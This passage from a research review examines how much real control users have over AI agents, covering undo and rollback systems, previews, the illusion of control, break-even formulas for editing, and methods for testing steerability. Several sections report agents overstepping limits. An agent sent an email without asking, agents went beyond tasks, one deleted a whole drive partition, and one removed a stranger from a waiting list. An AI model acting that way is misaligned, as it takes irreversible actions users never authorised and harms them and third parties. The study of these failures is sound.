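The differences in recovery control and trust were statistically significant, with effect sizes of 0.51 and 0.55. The agent's recorded work was the same, so the differences did not come from better work by the agent. The interface itself made people feel more able to recover from mistakes. But a recording cannot show whether a rollback would have worked in live applications, or whether an edit would have led the agent to a better result.

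Participants used the rollback control 17 times with TaskVM and four times with the chat. Thirteen of the 17 were in tasks whose script did not call for an undo. People may simply use a control more when they can see it, and nobody assessed whether the rollbacks were good decisions.

Higher trust would be a problem if people stopped noticing errors. The overconfidence figures are mildly reassuring, but they come from very few responses. Average confidence was about 70% with both interfaces. Participants answered every question about the state of the task correctly in 12 of 21 responses with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat. Only eight people could be compared across both interfaces, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

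### Nobody succeeded with both interfaces

It is uncertain whether TaskVM helped people intervene. The identical success rates suggest that it did not, but the individual results cast doubt on this. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither and nobody with both.

If success with one interface had nothing to do with success with the other, the expected number succeeding with both would be

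37 × (18/37) × (18/37) ≈ 8.8

The chance of seeing none would be about one in a billion. At the scripted point, chance would give about four people out of 34, and there were again none.

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individual participants intervened, but that explanation doesn't fit well. If some people were better at intervening, more than nine should have succeeded with both interfaces. Instead, everyone with two scores succeeded with exactly one. The one person who succeeded with neither had no score for either interface, and the researchers counted missing scores as failures.

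The order in which people used the interfaces may explain the pattern. Nineteen people started with TaskVM and 18 with the chat. If everyone had succeeded only with their second interface, 18 people would have succeeded only with TaskVM and 19 only with the chat. Counting one of those 19 as a failure because of missing scores gives the published split. Success only with the first interface would fit equally well. The pattern could also come from how the researchers assigned or scored the tests. The first thing to examine would be the results by order, which the paper does not report. Until someone explains the pattern, the equal success rates are poor evidence that the two interfaces give equal control.

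A follow-up with a live agent does not fill this gap, because it had no chat for comparison and nobody judged whether the tasks succeeded. Fourteen participants from the main study returned to try TaskVM on their own tasks. In the main study, they had rated their workload almost 25 points lower with TaskVM than with the chat on a 100-point scale, while those who did not return had reported almost no difference. Two of the fourteen asked for automatic checkpoints, one at every step and the other wherever a failure was likely.

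### When students regretted delegating

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied which actions people most want to approve. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks, including emailing a professor and checking an assignment before submission. The researchers classed the email as moderate stakes and the assignment as high stakes.

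| Rating out of 5 | Email | Assignment check |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.70 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Wanted the agent to ask first | 4.65 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent less with the email than with the assignment and wanted it to ask first, although more was at stake with the assignment. All 20 commented that it had sent the email without asking. One said it had done a good job but that sending without a check was risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, where the user regrets that the agent took an action they would not have authorised, even if they accept the quality of the work.

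The researchers conclude that irreversibility and visibility to other people seem to matter more than stakes. A simpler description is that students objected when the agent took the final step. Submitting an assignment is also irreversible, but the agent only checked the files and left the submission to the student. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect the email's quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot separate these explanations.

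The regret arose even when the agent had followed instructions. One student had asked it to send the email but expected to review it first. Reversible actions could also cause discomfort. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. An agent should at least report such a change, but asking permission each time would bring back the approval fatigue described earlier.

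In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found similar complaints outside the laboratory. They used an AI model to identify 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about agents. In 7.5% of them the agent went beyond the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. Only 1.2% involved an agent that asked too often. People choose what to post, so these figures do not show how common each problem is.

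Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews before the agent acted. A preview suits an email because the user mainly needs to judge the text and the recipients. No agent in the study offered a preview, so the study cannot show whether previews would remove the regret or whether students would keep reading them after the first few.

### Why undo can work where a preview fails

For other actions, a preview can show too little, as in the Codex example from Zhong and colleagues. With undo, the user can judge the change itself. In the earlier formula for repairing errors, seeing the change makes an error easier to find, and undo makes it easier to repair. The user has actual control as long as they can both see the change and undo it.

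The YoloFS system keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files it created, changed or deleted, and it can return to the state before the command. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and keeps or rejects them.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten tasks and prompted the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but the user could still reject them because they had not reached the real files.

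A program played the user in these tests, so nobody knows how many people would have rejected the last three changes. In one, a setup script had replaced the project's settings. The agent treated this as normal, and a person might too. With undo, users don't have to predict a change's effects, but they still have to recognise when an effect is bad.

Undo can also reduce interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without, with nearly the same success rate. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password cannot be undone.

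### Where undo fails

An undo button may not restore an earlier state exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state, the user or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The email to forty people fails the third condition, even if the user can delete every copy.

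Restoring a file exactly as it was before an agent's edit can erase work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a colleague's later edit. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Tests of undo should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

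The record needed to undo an agent's action may be missing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 42 of 695 failures as having no effective repair. In one, an agent clearing a project's temporary files deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. In another, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of file misuse, and 40% of those with a known outcome involved some permanent loss.

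It is hard to say how much of an agent's work is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115, or 57%, as irreversible. Anthropic's estimate, mentioned earlier, is much lower at 0.8%, but it counts the actions agents take rather than the tools available to them, and most of those actions may be harmless reading or editing. The tool labels are also drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI, only 75 ratings matched.

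Rollback is especially unreliable when the agent must do it by clicking through applications, as in TaskVM. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents into a wrong state and tested whether they could return to an earlier one. They judged success by comparing the screens and also by repeating the remaining steps of the original task, because a screen can look right while a hidden setting is wrong. TaskVM's checker could miss such an error because it checks only the screen.

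Agents rarely tried to go back unless told to. Explicit instructions raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best models often failed. These models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are older than the one in TaskVM, so current agents may do better. For two weaker models, adding a recovery step slightly lowered the success rate on the whole task, although the results varied between runs. Using an application's own undo function or restoring a saved copy is safer than asking the agent to retrace its steps.

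Users may also misunderstand what a rollback covers. Rolling back an agent's context does not by itself reverse what the agent did outside it, as with AGDebugger and as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out for agents in general. A "go back" button in a chat might make the agent forget the email it sent without unsending it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and reversing effects outside the agent was even rarer.

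The best time to make an action reversible is before the agent takes it. The software can save a copy of a file before an edit, or hold an email in the outbox. While the meeting errand's email waits, the interface should show the forty recipients, the time when the message will go out and a button to cancel it. Once the email has gone out, the interface should replace the cancel button with an offer to send a correction. A long wait makes a mistake easier to stop but delays every correct message, so it suits an email about a meeting next week better than one about a meeting that starts in five minutes.

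## When control improves the result and when it only feels better

If an agent is about to email forty people by mistake, a cancel button helps only if the user notices the recipients in time, but the button may reassure the user either way. How much control people feel can differ from how much they improve the result, because they rarely see what would have happened without their intervention. They judge their influence by whether they took part, what they expected and how well things turned out, among other cues.

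### The illusion of control

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defines the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds justify. Langer predicted that choice, competition, familiarity and involvement, which are features of skilled activities, would make people overconfident in games of chance.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of Langer's six studies. In one, 53 office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Of these, 27 picked their own ticket, and the experimenter handed tickets to the other 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In the other study, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at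 once. They could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

People may hold on to a ticket for other reasons. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that the $1 tickets carried pictures of football players, so people may have picked a player they liked. They may also have expected to regret selling a ticket they had chosen if it won.

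Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, people who chose their own lottery numbers were no more confident of winning than people who received random ones. In a later experiment, choice raised people's confidence when it improved their odds. When the six numbers had chances of winning that ranged from 10% to 60%, people who could choose bet $0.25 of a $0.50 bonus and the others bet $0.20. When each number had a 35% chance, people bet $0.18 whether or not they had chosen their number.

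In some of the experiments, people rated a box they had chosen as slightly more likely to contain a prize than one they had been assigned. With three boxes, the averages were 35.6% and 32.1%. But most participants gave their box the same chance as the others. The rest seem to have believed from the start that one box was luckier, and then picked it. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. The boxes were given unequal chances by 22.0% of those who had chosen a box, 22.2% of those who had received one at random and 20.7% of those who answered before anyone had a box.

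So merely offering a choice is probably not enough to make people feel in control. Users who feel more in control with an editable plan probably believe that their edits affect the result, and they may be right. The belief is more likely to be wrong when things usually turn out well, as the phone experiment described earlier suggested. Clark and Wohl note that frequent action has a similar effect, so someone who approves every step of a capable agent's work is especially likely to overestimate their influence.

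### Controls and labels that do nothing

A placebo control has no effect on the thing it supposedly changes. Clark and Wohl describe one that helped patients with panic disorder. The patients breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some had a dial they believed could lower the level of the gas. The dial did nothing, but these patients had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious. The result that mattered was how anxious they felt, so a placebo could improve it.

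Slot machines can make players feel in control without improving their results. Some have a "stopper" button for braking the reels, but the machine has already determined the outcome when the reels start to spin. Players who win after pressing the button can still feel strongly that they caused the win. Other machines let players choose how many lines to bet on. Playing more lines brings small wins more often without changing the overall rate of return. Splitting an agent's work into many small approvals could similarly give the user frequent moments of apparent success without changing the result.

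A label can raise expectations without adding any control. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did the task three times, once with the mouse presented as normal, once as having AI that predicted and corrected its movements, and once as having AI that also used signals from a sensor under the student's other hand. The sensor was fake, and the mouse worked the same way throughout.

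| What students believed | Expected performance (out of 7) | Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | Missed clicks | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mouse | 3.61 | 5.54 | 9.0% | 39 |
| Predictive AI | 5.57 | 5.57 | 8.2% | 38 |
| AI with a body sensor | 5.64 | 5.60 | 9.0% | 36 |

Only the expectations differed significantly. To measure them, the researchers asked students to compare the coming round with the other set-ups, so anyone who believed the story was bound to expect more from the AI. The interviews afterwards are more informative. Most students said they had noticed some support from the AI, and several called the predictive version smoother or faster. Nobody suspected deception, even when the researchers asked about it.

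Expectations may hardly affect clicking, which is a well-practised skill. They could matter more when someone decides whether to check an agent's work, because a person who expects a good result has less reason to check it. The mouse study did not test this.

### Corrections that the system never used

The three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), suggest that people are poor at judging whether an AI improves after they use a control, which is how they might try to judge the control. In each experiment, participants reviewed an AI's answers over three rounds. The AI was right 80% of the time in every round, and nothing participants did could change that.

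In the first experiment, 107 people looked at photographs in which the system had drawn boxes around faces. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would learn from their responses between rounds. On average, these people mildly agreed that it used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7), although it used none.

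People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had become worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that spending time on a correction makes the error easier to remember. They also write that correcting lowered people's trust and their estimates of accuracy, but this experiment gives only weak support for that claim, because the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = .050) and trust did not differ significantly.

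The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Depending on the group, participants gave no feedback, corrected the subject and rated the words, or did both and also chose better words. This time all groups, including those who gave no feedback, thought the system had become more accurate, so giving feedback cannot explain the improvement they imagined.

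Honeycutt and colleagues think the two tasks had opposite effects because a face is either in a box or not, whereas the most relevant words are partly a matter of opinion. Participants may have gradually come to accept the system's reasoning. But the tasks also differed in their material and in how much the system explained, so the experiments do not establish the cause. They do show that users can think a system has improved or worsened when it has not changed. After a re-prompt, an agent's interface should therefore mark what changed in the new version, so that the user does not have to rely on a general impression.

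Satisfaction is also a poor guide to control, because someone can be pleased with a good answer without having had much say in it. In Pyae's survey of chatbot users, satisfaction was well above felt control. While 83% agreed that the chatbot helped them with their tasks, only 45% agreed that they felt in control. The correlation between satisfaction and felt control was 0.32, so they shared only about a tenth of their variation (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The actual correlation may be stronger, because the survey asked about felt control with a single question, and imprecise measurement tends to weaken the observed correlation.

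### Getting people to use a better tool

Control can improve results even when the user's changes add nothing. People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which people had an incentive to forecast well and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes people could make.

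Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can reduce the average error even if the adjustments make those forecasts worse, as long as enough additional people use the algorithm. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 20 points on average and the algorithm's are off by 15. If 40 of 100 people use the algorithm, the average error is 18 points. Now suppose that 70 people use it because they can adjust it, and that their adjustments add half a point to its average error. The average error across all 100 people still falls, to (70 × 15.5 + 30 × 20) / 100 = 16.85 points.

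This works only when the algorithm is better than the person. If an agent is worse than its user at a task, the same reassurance would lead the user to hand over work they should have kept.

### What clinicians added to a prediction model

In other cases the user's changes improve the result directly. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave a model that predicted type 2 diabetes from patients' records to 74 healthcare workers, including doctors, nurses and paramedics. Participants steered the model, which was not an agent, by changing its training data.

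Half of the participants manually chose which measurements the model should use, such as blood pressure or age, and set upper and lower limits for each. The other half had an automated tool that found problems in the data and proposed corrections, which they could review and select. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model several times.

| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 37 |
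| Achieved a more accurate model than the original | 84% | 67% |
| Average share of a person's attempts that improved accuracy | 71% | 51% |

The gap between the percentages in the second row amounts to only about six people, but accuracy scores as a whole were significantly higher with manual control (p < .001). People in the manual group clicked more but did not retrain the model significantly more often, so their advantage probably did not come from more tries. Trust did not change significantly in either group, and people with more accurate models did not trust the system significantly more. In most of the experiments described earlier, by contrast, ratings improved without clearly better results.

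The clinicians had knowledge about patients that the system lacked. For example, the records contained many zeros, and a clinician knows that a living patient cannot have a blood pressure of zero. Setting a lower limit removes such values. All participants had cared for people with diabetes and said they knew how the measurements related to the disease. But the study did not record the reason for each change, so some of the gain may have come from trial and error.

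With manual control, some participants made the model worse, and one warned that "incorrect changes can be too risky" with medical data. Bhattacharya and colleagues add that users could introduce bias or fit the model too closely to one set of records, so that it performs worse on new patients. They recommend combining manual and automated corrections, having users' colleagues approve changes, and letting users return to earlier versions.

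Similar knowledge helped the researchers who used Cocoa on their own questions and the person who told the AI that "Unknown" was not a genre. The currency task in *Plan-Then-Execute* instead required users to know a rule about how the agent read plans, and the software could have checked plans against that rule more reliably.

The clinicians could also see the model's accuracy after each attempt and try again, whereas people who edited a plan had to predict what the agent would do with it. A control is most likely to improve the result when the user knows something the agent cannot look up and can soon see whether the change worked. In the meeting errand, the agent can read the attendees' calendars, but only the user may know that one of them is about to leave the project and doesn't need to come.

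### A break-even point for editing

Even a well-informed user sometimes spoils good work, and this matters more when most of the work is good. A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Let e be the share of tasks that the agent would fail without help, f the share of those failures that the user repairs, and h the share of good results that the user spoils. Then

net gain = e × f − (1 − e) × h

The first part is the failures that editing turns into successes, and the second is the successes that it turns into failures. They are equal when

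e = h / (f + h)

Editing improves results overall only if the agent fails more often than this.

The tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* give some values for f and h. In the currency task, the agent always failed on its own, and people who could only edit the plan succeeded 10% of the time, so f = .10. In the alarm task, editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%, so h = 1 − 75/95 = .21. With these values, editing improves the result only if the agent alone would fail more than .21/.31, or about 68%, of the time. In the flight task, editing lowered the success rate only from 98% to 92%, so h = .06 and, with the same f, the break-even failure rate is about 38%.

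These numbers are only an illustration, because they combine different tasks and the small drop in the flight task could be chance. Users can also be much better at repairing bad results. In the data analysis experiment, the AI always failed when it worked alone, but people with the structured interfaces reached the right answer without a hint about 70% of the time. That experiment could not measure h because the AI produced no good results for users to spoil, so the last column of the table combines f = .70 with an assumed h of .06.

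| Share of tasks the agent fails alone | Change in successes per 100 tasks, f = .10 and h = .21 | f = .10 and h = .06 | f = .70 and h = .06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +3.8 | +6.8 | +54.8 |
| 50% | −5.5 | +2.0 | +32.0 |
| 20% | −14.8 | −2.8 | +9.2 |
| 5% | −19.5 | −5.2 | −2.2 |
| Break-even point | 68% | 38% | 8% |

As agents improve, users have fewer failures to repair and more good results to spoil. An editing feature that improved an early agent's results can therefore worsen a later agent's, even if people use it the same way. If an agent fails 5% of the time and users repair 70% of its failures, editing improves the results overall only if users spoil fewer than 3.7% of the good ones.

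A better agent would probably change f and h too. Its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower f. But it might also lower h by questioning harmful edits, for example by pointing out that deleting a step removes the time of an alarm.

An interface can direct users to the doubtful cases so that they do not have to edit everything. Suppose an agent fails 5 of 100 tasks and marks 10 tasks as uncertain, including 4 of the 5 failures. If users with f = .70 and h = .06 edit only the marked tasks, they repair 2.8 failures and spoil about 0.4 good results on average, for a net gain of 2.4 successes. Editing all 100 tasks would produce a net loss of 2.2.

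The formula also treats all failures as equally serious. If repairing a failure matters ten times as much as avoiding a spoiled result, the break-even point becomes h / (10f + h). With f = .10 and h = .21, it falls from 68% to 17%. Reviewing a large payment is therefore worthwhile even when the agent is usually right, but putting the same effort into reviewing a set of alarms could make them worse.

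Approval prompts fit the same formula if f is the share of harmful requests users stop and h is the share of legitimate ones they refuse. In the comparison of four approval screens described earlier, the break-even point was between 15% and 16% for every screen, because f and h rose in about the same proportion.

### Whether felt control is worth having for its own sake

If editing stops improving results, designers could remove it, or keep it because people like it. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) provides good evidence that people do like it. In the study, 116 people played a cooking game with an AI partner and earned a bonus for each dish delivered. In some rounds, players could encourage or discourage two of the partner's behaviors, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In others, they could see the partner's settings but not change them, or could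 not see them at all.

After adjusting for the number of dishes delivered, McDonald and Gonzalez found that players rated the partner they could control as more effective and more enjoyable than the one with fixed settings. They estimated that control raised the effectiveness rating by 0.94 points on a 21-step scale and that each extra dish raised it by 0.64, so control had about the same effect on the rating as one and a half extra dishes. Most players also chose the controllable partner for the final round.

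In three of the five kitchen layouts, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. Players may also not have known which settings scored best.

These players were reasonable to choose the partner they enjoyed. People spend much of their lives working, so a more pleasant way of getting the same result is a benefit. Clark and Wohl cite research in which even mistaken beliefs about control improved the well-being of people who had lost control through illness, grief or old age. A few harmless settings can also improve the result if they persuade someone to use an agent that does a job better than they can.

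A feeling of control can do harm, though, because it affects what people do next. It can keep gamblers betting on games that favour the house and, as with the unused edit buttons discussed earlier, it may make an agent's users less careful. A control that does nothing could also backfire when users find out. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies of human teams in which people who gave their views trusted the decision-makers less if those views were ignored.

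Whether a limited control does harm depends largely on whether users take it for a safeguard. In the meeting errand, choosing between "Hi all" and "Dear colleagues" gives the user a small but real say, and nobody would think it protects them from a mistake. But a button marked "Review and send" suggests that they can catch mistakes before the message goes out. If the review screen leaves out the forty recipients, the user would be better off without the button, because pressing it feels like having checked.

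## Testing whether an interface gives real control

To find out whether a "Review and send" button protects users, a designer has to watch people use it when the agent has made a mistake. A fair comparison between an editable plan and re-prompting in a chat needs tasks on which either interface could do better, and it has to measure control in some way besides asking people how they felt.

### Setting up the comparison

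Each task needs a result that someone can check against a standard written beforehand. In the meeting errand, the five attendees and nobody else should get the message, the new time should suit all five, and no other event should move. With a task like "write a nicer announcement", it is much harder to tell whether an intervention helped.

About half of the tasks should contain flawed agent work and half sound work, because users can only spoil work that was sound. Ideally, each task has both a flawed and a sound version. For the meeting errand, one plan might name the "team" list, and an otherwise identical plan might name the five attendees. Each version should appear equally often with each interface, so that neither interface gets the easier errors. Agents fail less often than this in ordinary use, so researchers should report the rates of repaired failures and spoiled successes separately.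 Designers can put both rates into the earlier formula for net gain, along with their own agent's failure rate.

A fair set of planted errors includes some that the new interface might hide, such as a "notify team" step that doesn't list the recipients, and some that arise only after the agent starts work. Researchers may otherwise plant only errors that the interface displays well. Mistakes from the agent's own failed runs are more realistic than invented ones.

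Researchers should give the new interface and the chat interface the same model, instructions, tools and time limit. If the new one has an undo button or a side panel, the chat should have it too, unless they are testing that feature. They should also run the agent alone several times on every task to see what would have happened without a user.

Participants need the same training on both interfaces. Yang and colleagues gave people an unscored practice task with each one, then six minutes to explore it. But most people already know how to use a chat, so equal practice may not produce equal skill. Before the scored tasks, each participant should show that they can edit a step and stop the agent. Half should start with the chat and half with the new interface.

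### What to record

| Measure | How to record it | In the meeting errand |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | Ask separately about the agent's actions and the result | "I could influence who received the message" |
| Errors caught | Count the flawed tasks in which the user identifies the error, and those in which they fix it | The user notices the forty recipients, then shortens the list |
| Good work spoiled | Count the sound tasks that end up wrong | The user deletes the step that tells the attendees |
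| Final quality | Have someone who doesn't know which interface the user had apply the written standard | The calendar and the sent message |
| Time | Measure from reading the request to accepting the result | Includes reading the plan and waiting for the agent |
| Confidence | Ask after each task, then compare the answer with the actual result | "How likely is it that the right people were told?" |

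Participants should rate their control before they learn whether they succeeded. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) cites an experiment in which news of success or failure changed people's sense of agency even though their actions had been nearly identical.

The researchers should also name their main measure in advance. If they test six unrelated measures at the 5% level and the interfaces don't differ at all, the chance that at least one difference looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

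### Testing a single edit

Comparing whole interfaces shows what people achieve with them, but it does not show whether a particular control works. For that, researchers can test one edit directly:

1. Save the agent's state just before the edit, and write down what the edit should change and what should stay the same.
2. Run the agent from that point many times without the edit.
3. Run it the same number of times with the edit.
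4. Run it again with a control edit that rewords the plan without changing its meaning.

The measure is a version of ΔP, introduced earlier:

edit effect = P(intended result | edit) − P(intended result | no edit)

In an invented example, a user replaces "the team list" with the names of the five attendees. Each version of the plan is run 20 times. The message goes only to those five people in 4 runs with the original plan, 5 with the reworded plan and 17 with the edited plan. The edit effect is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 0.9. Rewording the plan made little difference, so the effect comes from the meaning of the edit. The researchers should also count how often the edit changed something it shouldn't have, such as the meeting time.

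One run of each kind would not be enough because the agent's results can vary from run to run, as with AGDebugger. *AgentLens* (2026) reports running a coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios with the same setup. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

Variation between runs also affects averages over many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that an agent's benchmark score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on 500 tasks takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. In the study of plan compliance described earlier, one model fixed 191 bugs with the standard plan and 196 when the test phase was moved after the fix.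 The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues counted only bugs on which the model had given the same result in three identical runs. On those bugs, the success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

A large edit effect takes far fewer runs to detect than a small one. Twenty runs of each kind were enough in the invented example, but detecting an increase from 50% to 60% would take about 385 of each.

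The control edit is needed because any change to the text might alter what the agent does. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compares a model's internal state on the same series of actions with and without a plan in its history. It warns that the two versions also differ in length and text position, and recommends controls such as filler of the same length or a plan with its parts shuffled.

Researchers have to score what the agent does, because its text can change while its actions stay the same. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent's decision to move a file depended on whether the file was locked. The researchers edited the file's status in the finished reasoning of two small models. The edits sometimes made the matching action more probable but changed what the agent did in only one pair of cases. One edited text listed a file as unlocked and still concluded that the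 agent should not touch it. When a user corrects an assumption, the agent should therefore also redo the conclusions it drew from that assumption.

The wording of an edit may matter too. In *Thought Branches* (2025), models often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences that researchers inserted into their reasoning. Replacement sentences that the model generated itself changed its plans more often. Both papers concern edits to a model's reasoning, but agents may follow changes to an approved plan more reliably. Researchers should test edits in the form the product passes to the agent.

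They can also take the edits that participants made in the main comparison and rerun the agent with and without each one. This shows whether a failure came from a bad edit or from an agent that did not follow a good one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a plan that doesn't suit the task from an agent that departs from its plan. Suppose users make the right edit in 30% of flawed tasks, and the edit raises the success rate on those tasks by 65 percentage points. The gain across all flawed tasks is then about 0.30 × 65, or 20 points. Even an agent that followed every edit perfectly could raise the gain to at most 30 points, unless users noticed more errors.

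### A formal definition of steerability

In August 2026, Wang, Yang, Lieret and colleagues, in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, proposed a more general measure for coding agents. They divide an agent's run into segments with control points, such as a choice between two approaches or a request for confirmation. They define response steerability as

S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

Here τ′ is the run after the user intervenes at a control point, and τ* is a reference run that makes the change the user intended. The function sim measures how similar the two runs are, and E is the average over control points and interventions. A high score means that after an intervention, the agent usually does roughly what the user intended.

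The score has a weakness, because an agent can do well while ignoring the user. Suppose the meeting errand takes ten actions and the user corrects only the recipients. An agent that disregards the correction still matches nine of the ten actions in the reference run. If sim is the share of matching actions, the agent scores 0.9. Subtracting the score of a run without the intervention, τ₀, solves this:

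steering gain = E[sim(τ′, τ*) − sim(τ₀, τ*)]

The agent that ignored the correction now scores 0. But an agent that followed it perfectly would score only 0.1, because the recipients are one action among ten. If a task has several good solutions, an agent that chose a different one would also lose points. For most interfaces, it is simpler to compare the facts the user wanted to change, as the edit-effect test does.

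Wang, Yang and colleagues also define structural steerability, which is how closely the agent's control points match those in an expert's demonstration. An agent could follow every correction and still score badly because it never stops before sending an email. They define verifiability as how often people judge the agent's work correctly. The paper gives no measured values for any of these measures, so nobody can yet say what a good score would be.

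Because their measures require many human decisions, they suggest training simulated users to supply some of them. They warn that today's simulated users behave too much alike and are too cooperative. A simulated user that carefully reads every plan would make an interface look safer than it is. The edit-effect test avoids this problem because it needs only the edits and doesn't require a user to notice the error.

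### Measuring the sense of agency without asking

Participants may report more control because they think the researchers hope for it. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* mentions this as a possible weakness of direct questions. Psychologists have therefore looked for signs of agency that do not depend on deliberate reports.

The best known is intentional binding. When people do something on purpose and it has an effect, they tend to perceive the action and the effect as closer together in time than they were. In the original procedure, which *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. They press a key, hear a tone and report where the hand was either when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. The experimenter compares these reports with those from trials in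 which the key press or the tone occurs alone. A quicker method is to have people estimate the time between the key press and the tone.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* describes experiments that used the quicker method. In one, 47 people pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right" less than a second later, and a game character then moved that way. In some rounds participants chose the direction, and in others the computer chose it at random. After adjusting for the true length of each gap, the researchers found that people judged the gap between the key press and the voice as about 74 milliseconds shorter than the gap between the voice and the movement. This is part of the evidence that people felt agency over the computer's action but not over the outcome.

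The size of the binding effect did not differ significantly between rounds in which participants chose the direction and rounds in which the computer did, even though participants had full control over the direction in the first case and none in the second. Only their answers about who had caused the movement reflected this difference, so in this experiment asking participants directly was a better guide to their actual control than measuring binding.

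Researchers also disagree about what binding measures. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, it occurs whenever people link a cause to an effect, even when experiments control for intention. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024) also challenges the connection with intention. But Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, found more compression when people acted than when they were passive, and concluded that intention matters.

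Binding experiments use gaps of less than a second, while an agent may work for several minutes, and nobody has shown that the effect means the same thing over that time. Binding also concerns the link between an action and its effect, but someone directing an agent often has to choose between options first. Toida points to magicians who steer a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels free to choose. An agent that offers three options could steer its user in a similar way, and binding would not reveal it. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, notes doubts about whether such measures predict how users fare, and uses a six-item questionnaire instead.

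Researchers could also measure felt control in the same units as actual control. After a task, they could ask the user, "Out of 100 errands like this, how many would turn out right with your changes, and how many if the agent had worked alone?" The difference between the two answers is the user's estimate of ΔP. If a user answers 90 and 60 but the real rates are 90 and 85, they have overestimated their influence by 25 points. Paying participants a bonus for accurate estimates would give them a reason to answer carefully.

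### Live agents and recorded runs

Researchers must also decide whether participants will direct a live agent or watch a recorded run. A recording shows everyone the same mistakes at the same moments, so it works well for comparing how much control people feel and how often they notice errors. But as in the TaskVM study, it cannot show whether their corrections would have worked.

A live agent can respond to any correction, and the final result is real. But because the agent's runs vary, some participants will get a flawed plan and others a sound one. This adds noise to the comparison, so the researchers need more participants.

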